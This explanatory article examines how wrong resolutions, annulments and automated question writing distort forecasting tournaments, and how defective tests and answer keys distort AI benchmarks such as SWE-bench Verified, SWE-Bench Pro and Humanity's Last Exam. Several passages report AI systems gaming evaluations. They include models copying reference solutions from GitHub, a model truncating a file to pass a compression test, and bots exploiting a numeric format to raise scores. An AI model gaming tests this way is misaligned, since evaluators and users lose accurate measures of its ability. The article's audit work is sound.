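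Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving such questions out. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which had AI models bet on Kalshi, excluded a market whose answer depended on which ranking of AI models the operator chose. Plausible rankings could disagree on the same day. The researchers expect such contracts to become rarer as markets mature and settle on standard rules. That seems optimistic for questions about new events, which have no standard rules yet.

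### Lost questions and lost power

Even a perfect tournament needs many questions to separate skill from luck. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone who is always off by 10 percentage points. If the true probabilities are around 50%, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and about a 2% chance after 400.

Random annulments only slightly increase the effect of luck on an average score. That effect shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so losing 8 questions out of 100 makes it about 4% larger.

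Wrong resolutions make it much harder to tell forecasters apart when the forecasters are confident. The earlier example had two forecasters who report 95% and 80% on events with a true probability of 95%. Without errors, it takes about 34 questions for the gap between their scores to reach twice its standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A 2% error rate raises this to about 78 questions, and a 5% rate to about 380. Liu and Chen's correction would reduce the 380 to about 75, provided the tournament knew the error rate.

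If the tournament instead annulled 5% of its questions at random, it would need about 36. This is a strong reason to annul a question when the evidence is doubtful, as long as the doubt is equally likely under either outcome. The argument is weaker for questions near 50%, where wrong resolutions barely change anyone's expected score.

Errors and annulments also come in clusters. Bosse and colleagues' expert found that three of 100 questions needed annulling. In all three the data were unavailable, in one case because of the US government shutdown. In a tournament with 20 questions about US economic statistics, a shutdown could remove all of them at once. The organizers may lose less information than this suggests, because the questions were probably related. If the score differences on the 20 questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would provide about as much information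 as two independent questions. But the economists in the tournament would lose most of their chances to show what they know.

Clustered wrong resolutions are worse than clustered annulments. If a resolver misreads a term that appears in 20 questions, the errors don't average out. Adding more questions with the same term makes the ranking more precise but no more accurate.

Market data suggest that disputes cluster by the source used to resolve the question. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counted 1,634 disputes in 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.08% for markets that relied on an automated price feed and 3.79% for those that used entertainment-industry sources such as box-office trackers. The second rate is based on only 18 disputes, and a disputed resolution isn't necessarily wrong. Still, someone who mostly forecasts films probably faces more contested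 rulings than someone who forecasts cryptocurrency prices.

### Rankings across different questions

Most forecasters answer only some of a tournament's questions, so annulling a question changes only some forecasters' scores. Suppose two equally good forecasters each have an average Brier score of 0.10 on nine questions, where lower is better. Each then answers a different tenth question with a true probability of 50%. Each expects to score 0.25 on that question, for an average of 0.115 across all ten. If the platform annuls one of those two questions, the forecaster who answered it goes back to 0.10 and moves ahead of the other.

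Plain averages can reward forecasters for skipping questions even when no questions are annulled. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. If they do, the choice itself could be evidence of skill.

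Tournaments and researchers have several ways to make scores comparable:

- Good Judgment Open's relative scores add nothing for a skipped question or an annulled one, so forecasters who beat the crowd on an annulled question lose their lead.
- *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, treats unanswered questions as average performance. This keeps people with few forecasts from looking unusually good or bad.
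- The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, according to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), filled in the days before a person's first forecast with the median score. It also rescaled the scores so that each question had the same spread on each day. Rescaling limits the influence of an ambiguous question, on which scores can differ by half a point.
- ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. Metaculus' peer score compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm for everyone else.

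Comparing forecasters with one another cancels the effect of a wrong resolution only if they all made the same forecast. Suppose nearly everyone enters 95%, the event happens, and the resolver records No. Most people's Brier scores are about 0.90, so the question looks very hard, and adjusting for difficulty protects them. But someone who entered 50% scores 0.25, which is about 0.65 better than most. Under Metaculus's peer score, that person would get about +230 points, compared with −64 if the resolver had been right. The gain would offset their losses on more than three similar questions where they knew less than everyone else.

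The top of a leaderboard is especially unreliable. MacKay won a 64-match World Cup tournament by 0.002 and concluded that the win was probably luck. In a yes-or-no tournament of that length, one wrong resolution would change the average score of someone who had forecast 90% on that question by 0.8/64 = 0.0125, about six times that margin. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), David Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and found that the most able had only a modest chance of winning, even with every question resolved correctly.

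### What tournaments have measured

Most of the evidence on wrong outcomes comes from theory, simulations and physical measurements. No major forecasting platform seems to have published an independent re-check of a random sample of its resolutions. Counting the resolutions that platforms later reversed wouldn't be enough to estimate the error rate, because people are more likely to complain about a mistake that hurt them, and nobody may notice one on an obscure question.

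A proper audit wouldn't take very long. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, with help from AI tools. At that speed, checking 300 questions would take 65 hours. The auditor shouldn't know the original resolution or the crowd forecast, because either could influence a close call.

There is even less evidence on biased annulments, because an annulled question has no official outcome to compare with the others. A platform can still work out how much the missing outcomes could matter by rescoring its leaderboard with different combinations of Yes and No for the annulled questions. If the same forecasters lead under every combination, the annulments didn't change who won.

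According to Wilson, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its early 2026 bot tournament. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that every question was yes-or-no and that two bots' forecasts were always near 50% and 10 points apart. If the 30 annulled questions had counted and had all favored the same bot, the gap between the bots' average Brier scores would have changed by about 0.009. Luck alone could easily produce a gap of 0.011 over 327 questions. So even if the annulments all hurt the same bot, they would be unlikely to put a poor bot ahead of a much better one, but they could easily change the order of bots with nearly equal scores.

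## Writing and resolving questions by machine

A tournament needs more questions to separate bots with nearly equal scores. Each question has only one outcome, which is little evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 65%.

If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 65% by an average of just 0.0025 on the Brier score. That lead takes about 1,340 questions to reach twice its standard deviation. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

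Resolving 1,000 questions by hand takes 217 hours at 13 minutes each, and someone has to write them first. Programs have long been able to produce questions from regular data such as stock prices and weather readings, but those questions cover few topics and their outcomes tend to be correlated. Bosse and colleagues describe a system that FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, built to produce more varied questions. Its AI agents search the web for things to ask about, write the questions and later resolve them.

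### From news article to forecasting question

The system generates questions from "seeds", pieces of text that supply a specific subject. In fall 2025, the researchers used 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 stock index. Without seeds, language models tended to produce questions that were repetitive, too broad in topic, or unconnected to current events.

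An agent reads each seed, searches the web and writes one to seven rough questions. In earlier experiments without the search step, models wrote questions about events that were no longer possible, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission that had already been postponed to 2026. They also invented sources for resolving the questions.

Another agent adds dates and resolution criteria to each draft. One finished question asks whether at least eight of Bulgaria's new F-16 fighter jets will "physically arrive in-country" by the end of 2025. The word "physically" excludes jets that Bulgaria has accepted but not yet flown home.

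Separate agents then check each question for three things:

- **Quality:** would more research and better judgment usually lead to a better forecast?
- **Ambiguity:** will the resolution be clear?
- **Resolvability:** will an AI agent be able to find the answer?

The first two checks use a scale of "bad", "meh", "good" and "great", and only questions rated "great" on both pass. To pass the third, a question must get the answer "very certainly yes". The ambiguity check serves roughly the same purpose as the clairvoyance test, and the resolvability check covers what that test misses. A fourth agent forecasts each question. The researchers had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that they kept them.

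Finally, to remove duplicates, a program groups questions with similar meanings, and a language model looks for repeats within each group. Of the 14,073 full questions the agents had written, 1,499 remained after the checks. The researchers could throw out so many because judging a question is much easier than writing a good one.

Removing duplicates doesn't make the remaining questions independent. When GPT-5.2 compared random pairs from the same topic, it rated 70% of them completely different and found no duplicates. But the set includes separate questions on the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes and the total storm energy in the 2025 Atlantic season. A quiet October would make No more likely for all three. The 1,499 questions therefore provide less information than 1,499 unrelated ones would.

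The researchers also hired outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The automated checks had evidently missed some problems that the forecasters caught.

### Is the system better than Metaculus?

Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, and three needed annulling. They estimate the system's annulment rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is slightly above 3% because their method in effect adds one annulled and one valid question to the sample, giving 4 out of 102. They conclude that the system writes clear, resolvable questions more reliably than Metaculus, whose historical annulment rate is about 8%.

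The sample suggests that the system's true rate is below 8%, but the interval includes 8%, so it doesn't establish this. If the true rate were 8%, only about 4% of random samples of 100 would contain three or fewer questions that needed annulling. A larger sample could have given a firmer answer. For example, if 12 of 300 questions had needed annulling, the interval would have run from about 2.3% to 6.9%, entirely below 8%.

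A bigger problem is that the two sets of questions are very different. FutureSearch's questions were all due to resolve within about three months of being written, while some Metaculus questions run for years, so their assumptions have more time to fail. The Metaculus rate may also include conditional questions that the site annulled by design.

Metaculus' bot tournaments are a fairer comparison because their questions also resolve within months. Metaculus annulled 3.5% of the questions in its early 2025 tournament and 9.2% in its early 2026 one. FutureSearch's 3.9% is close to the lower of those rates. That is impressive for a system that needs no human writers, but it doesn't show that the system does better than human writers.

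Metaculus also has thousands of forecasters with a reason to look for flaws and report them, because their scores depend on the resolution, whereas one expert checked a sample of the FutureSearch questions after the fact. That expert would have had no reason to annul a vaguely worded question if events gave it a clear answer. This may be why the outside forecasters rejected 8.1% of questions in advance but only 3% of the sample needed annulling.

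The strict resolvability check probably also affects which topics appear. An agent can easily look up whether a regulator has approved a drug, and regulatory and policy actions are the largest group in the set, at 22.5%. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the news articles they used favored current affairs over science and technology. A tournament organizer who wanted questions about progress in chemistry might find that far fewer than one in nine survived.

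### Where the automated resolver fails

In January 2026, the system resolved its own questions. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, each researched the answer. If they didn't all agree, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%.

In the expert's sample of 100, the system got four resolutions wrong, two of them because it failed to annul the question. Bosse and colleagues estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

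The resolver annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, although an annulment rate of 3.9% would mean that about 58 needed it. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Anyone who judged the questions by the system's own annulments would therefore think nearly all of them were sound.

One reason is that Gemini tends to rely on the short extracts on a search results page without checking whether the question's criteria allow that source. It can also fail to check the right source carefully. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 road safety grants on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. Gemini resolved the question because the current page's "last updated" date fell within that period, but that date doesn't show what changed. Opus either identified that it couldn't verify the answer or,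 with a different prompt, found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

AI agents also have trouble with websites where they must fill in a form, use a search box or click to load more data, and with finding exact figures in long PDFs. This matters less when news sites repeat the information, as they often do. But one question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

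A lack of news reports is good evidence that a major event, such as a US attack on Greenland, didn't happen. But hardly anyone would have reported it if the EU or Italy had published a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable, so a lack of reports can't settle that question. About 71% of the questions resolved No, so the system often had to decide whether something hadn't happened. If its mistakes lean toward No, forecasters who give low probabilities to obscure events will get better scores than they deserve.

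Using the same model as resolver and forecaster adds another risk. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best forecasting score on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. If Gemini misread a question the same way both times, it would get credit for a wrong answer. As an extreme case, suppose 2% of the yes-or-no questions were resolved incorrectly, and Gemini had given the wrong answer an 80% probability each time while GPT-5 gave it 50%. Correcting those resolutions would worsen Gemini's average score by 0.012 and leave GPT-5's unchanged, closing most of the 0.015 gap.

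Newer models may check their sources more carefully, but they will still need access to the right databases, and a question about an unreported event will remain hard to resolve.

### Voting, debate and human review

Asking several models to resolve a question works best if they make different mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same set of up to ten web sources for each question, answered Yes or No, and gave a confidence level. Kota counted an answer as correct if it matched Kalshi's resolution.

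The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence raised it to 83.43%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But Meta's model was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek's model got wrong.

Many of these shared errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. The index had passed that level, but the sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models also answered No. Like the Gemini agents with the sanctions list, the models treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the event hadn't happened.

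Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. This version was right only 76.11% of the time. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the paper's figures suggest that this had little effect. The models changed their answers only 88 times out of 3,567 chances, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better. The final scores imply that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time before it saw the others' reasoning, compared with 81% or 82% when tested alone. Most of the drop therefore happened before the debate, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. The experiment gives no reason to add a debate, but it doesn't show that debating does much harm.

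Agreement between the models helped predict which answers were right. When all three independently gave the same answer, they were right 88.34% of the time, compared with 57.82% for the majority answer when they split two to one. Confidence also helped, but only when the models agreed. On the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.87% of the time.

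A platform could therefore accept the unanimous, confident answers and send the rest to people. The table applies Kota's rates to 1,000 questions resolved by majority vote. It assumes that people take 13 minutes per question, as in the FutureSearch check, and make no mistakes.

| What people check | Questions checked | Hours of work | Wrong resolutions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 171 |
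| Split votes | 177 | 38 | 96 |
| Everything except unanimous, confident votes | 526 | 114 | 10 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 217 | 0 |

When people check the questions with split votes, they correct one error for every two or three questions. Extending the check to unanimous but less confident votes corrects one for every four, which still looks worthwhile. Among the remaining questions, people would have to check about 47 to find each error. The work could take more hours than estimated, because the questions people check would be harder than average.

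These rates may also be too optimistic. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median of the same questions used to measure accuracy, so the threshold could perform differently on new ones. The 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate markets, which makes the results less certain than 1,189 independent questions would. On the other hand, the models were far from the best available in 2026. Wen and colleagues' best model matched about 90% of UMA's decisions on disputed Polymarket questions, but it could search the web for itself, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

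Kota's models also had no option to annul. People checking disagreements would need that option, since models may disagree about a question because it has no fair answer. FutureSearch's Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, and all five of its annulments came from that group. Having a person resolve all 131, instead of another model, would have taken about 28 hours.

The rule can't catch mistakes that all the models make, as in the *Saturday Night Live* question. Using models from different companies helps only to a degree, as Kota's results show. A platform should therefore also have people check a random sample of unanimous answers to estimate how often the models are all wrong.

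### Question controls at ForecastBench and Metaculus

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of the difficulty by not asking a model to invent questions. It released 1,000 questions every two weeks, drawn equally from nine sources. Four were forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. From these, it preferred questions with a lot of trading or forecasting activity, which tend to be better written. A language model filtered out low-quality questions, and the system removed invalid ones every night.

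The other five sources were well-maintained datasets, such as a database of conflicts and protests around the world. A program inserted their figures into fixed templates, producing questions such as whether protests in Niger would rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure. Checking one template covers every question made from it, but a flaw in the template affects them all. ForecastBench resolved these questions using the latest available data, so a revised figure could change an answer. Good Judgment Open avoids this by using the first figure published.

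ForecastBench scored unresolved questions from the platforms against the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives quick results but can penalize a model for being more accurate than the crowd. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the crowd forecasts 70%. A model that forecasts 90% gets a provisional Brier score of 0.04, while one that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Once the question resolves, the first model's expected score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.13. Karger and colleagues therefore also reported scores for resolved questions alone.

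ForecastBench also required models to answer every question, so they couldn't improve their average by skipping hard ones. If a model gave no forecast, the system entered the crowd's forecast for a platform question and 50% for a dataset question.

Metaculus relies more on people. Its main bot tournaments, in the FutureEval series, have 300 to 500 questions per season and a $50,000 prize pool, according to Metaculus (2026). Some questions come from the main site, and others are written for the tournament. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes, in which software writes and resolves every question. Metaculus' *MiniBench* page says that this gives bot developers faster feedback but somewhat lowers question quality. Restricting full automation to the small tournaments is sensible, since a bad question there affects much less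 prize money.

In the main tournament, Metaculus gives some related questions less weight, so that one event doesn't count too many times. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, this had little effect on the early 2026 rankings. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have led, but the bots in eighth and tenth place would have swapped positions.

Metaculus also found a problem with the format of some numeric questions. One asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month, but the site treated the answer as a continuous quantity, which allowed fractional values such as 60.5. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. People had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus fixed this by converting such questions to a format with a separate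 outcome for each whole number. The wording was clear, so a check for ambiguity wouldn't have caught the problem.

### How much question errors matter now

The best bots now forecast about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, there would be a more than 90% chance of a gap at least that large. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

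ForecastBench results suggest the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

A few bad questions couldn't have changed the winner when the gap was 20 points, but now a single one could. Metaculus compares the teams using 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the recorded outcome divided by the professionals' probability. Suppose the bots forecast 95% and the professionals forecast 90%. The bots gain 5.4 points if the question resolves Yes and lose 69.3 if it resolves No, so a wrong resolution shifts the total by about 75 points. Averaged over 99 questions,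 the number that both teams answered in spring, that is about 0.75 points per question, almost three times the summer gap.

A single error like this is still small compared with luck. Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points per question, so if the professionals really were 0.26 points better, showing it would take roughly 600 times as many questions. Machines could write that many and bots could answer them, though professionals couldn't. But a larger set wouldn't correct for a resolver that keeps making the same kind of mistake.

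## Defective items in AI capability benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks grade solutions by running software tests. A test that rejects a correct solution rejects it for every model on every attempt, so repeating the evaluation doesn't average out the error. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, and its successors.

### How developers screened SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench item starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix and must write its own fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is gone. The other checks that the rest of the program still works.

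The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other valid fixes. In one item, a user reports that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". The report doesn't specify whether the library should obey the setting or remove it. But the tests accept only a solution that shows a two-sentence warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

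OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove defective items from SWE-bench. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 items, with three people checking each. OpenAI dropped an item if any reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

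### 59.4% of what?

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It audited 138 items that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

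That percentage amounts to 82 of the 138 audited items. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose items that o3 often failed, and those are more likely to be faulty. The 82 items make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share of defective items may be higher, since the audit skipped the other 362. o3 solved those reliably, so their tests accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones.

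In 49 of the 82 items, the tests were too narrow: they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One of these items comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show the data types that programmers have noted in their code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation` by name, which was added in the original fix but isn't in the task description. A model can therefore fix the diagrams correctly and still fail, because the tests crash before they check any diagram.

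In another 26 items, the tests were too wide: they checked for things not described in the report. An example comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division, and the reported bug is that it sometimes misses the answer zero. The developers' original change fixed this and two other problems. The tests cover all three, so models often fix the reported one and fail on the others. The remaining seven items had other faults.

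Three developers had checked each of these items in 2024 without reporting a serious fault. It is hard to read a test and imagine every correct solution it might reject. The 2026 reviewers had an easier job because they knew from o3's repeated failures where to look.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had identified as nearly impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the report doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The reports and fixes behind SWE-bench are public, and OpenAI got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce parts of them from memory. A high score may therefore partly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended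 a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Why defects matter more as models improve

The same defects account for a growing share of failures as models get better. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 50 of them can never be passed. A model that solves half of the 950 sound items fails the other 475 plus the 50 defective ones, so defects cause about 10% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound items fails about 48 of them plus the same 50 defective ones, so defects cause about 51% of its failures.

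In general, if a share d of the items can never be passed and a model solves a share s of the sound ones, the share of its failures that come from defects is

d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − s)).

The table gives this share for benchmarks with 5% and 16.4% defective items. The second figure is the defect rate that OpenAI's audit implies for SWE-bench Verified.

| Sound items solved | Failures due to defects (5% defective) | Failures due to defects (16.4% defective) |
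|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 28% |
| 80% | 21% | 50% |
| 95% | 51% | 80% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% |

An audit of a strong model's failures will find a high rate of defects among them even if the benchmark is fairly good. Defects also make progress look smaller. When a model goes from solving 95% of sound items to solving 99%, its failures on sound items fall by 80%. On a benchmark where 5% of items are defective and the model is marked wrong on all of them, its reported failure rate falls from 9.75% to 5.95%, a drop of only 39%.

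Items that accept any answer inflate scores, and they matter most for weak models. If 50 of 1,000 items accept any answer, a model that solves 5% of the other 950 gets about 51% of its passes from the faulty items, and it might seem to have the beginnings of an ability that it lacks.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored very well. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys caused more than half of the models' failures. Some of the remaining failures were real model errors. For example, in one sound question, someone stirs their coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and most of the models misidentified what "it" refers to.

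### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 software projects. They are longer than SWE-bench tasks, and each comes with a list of requirements and a list of the names the solution should use. These lists should prevent faults like the one in the pylint item.

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from the AI model Claude. Many of the tests barely checked what the task required. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

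A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had tests that required a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a check for "is not one of" should return true. The tests required it to return false. The original developers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026 according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.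 In the other, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions over details the prompt never specified.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass.
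- **Misleading prompts** point the model toward the wrong behavior. In one task, the description called for a single space where the test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the review's. These faults are easy to miss because a bad solution passes without any visible error.

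### How models scored 80% on a benchmark that was 30% broken

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the AI-assisted count and 69 by the engineers' count. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second. A model can sometimes pass such tasks by guessing an unstated name from the project's naming conventions, or by recalling or looking up the original solution.

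In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They found that a leading model had copied the original solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score. A copied solution also meets every hidden requirement, however unfair, because the developers wrote the tests to fit that solution.

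Copying can also change rankings. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on other tests.

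The replacement, DeepSWE, was built to avoid weak tests, but it has some too. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) checked 4,487 passing solutions on five coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent listed what each prompt required and wrote extra tests for anything the solution seemed to miss. A new test counted only if the original solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and another agent agreed that the prompt asked for that behavior. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions were wrong. On one DeepSWE task, the tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and a model passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

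Removing the wrong solutions cut the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Yao and colleagues checked only solutions that had passed the original tests, so correct solutions that those tests had rejected still counted as failures. The lower figure therefore isn't necessarily closer to the true pass rate.

Tests that reject valid solutions can also be common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for them in SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training models. Two AI systems from different companies judged whether the tests demanded more than the task description did, and an agent then wrote an alternative solution and ran the tests on it. The audit found tests that rejected a valid solution in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and both systems agreed on 963 of them. The rejections are certain because the tests were actually run, but the judgment that the solutions were valid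 depends on how the models read the task descriptions.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but only 190 tasks (26%) had faults resembling OpenAI's four types, compared with OpenAI's 30%. Of those 190, 141 had requirements the instructions didn't state, 34 had tests that checked too little, and 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. More than half of the 480 had problems only with the grading software or the environment. One test, for example, needed a program that wasn't installed, so the grader skipped the test and recorded a failure. Many of the other changes only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests. In another 22 tasks, the instructions gave away part of the solution.

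That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings without saying which tasks it had judged broken. So outsiders can't recalculate earlier scores with those tasks removed.

To check a repair, Dan and colleagues gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the original solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This check is a practical version of the clairvoyance test, since it shows whether a capable person can succeed using only the text. The engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

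Claude Opus 5 solved all but about four of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark (99.4%). This doesn't prove that the defects caused nearly all of the earlier failures, because the added instructions make some tasks easier and some of the 89 discarded tasks may have been hard as well as faulty. Scores this high also leave little room to distinguish the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, which is two fewer tasks than Opus 5.

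### Wrong answer keys

Exam-style benchmarks have simpler graders, but someone still has to write the answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution, AI models made eight attempts at each question, and the team's own experts decided whether each item was sound. They accepted 668 items unchanged.

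For items that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts then chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain "uncertain" because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialized knowledge to settle them.

Many of the errors were plain mistakes. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%. A chemistry question gave molecular masses that made its own conditions impossible to meet.

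All seven models in the results scored higher on the revised version:

| Model | Original score | Revised score | Original score on revised items | New score on revised items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
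| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

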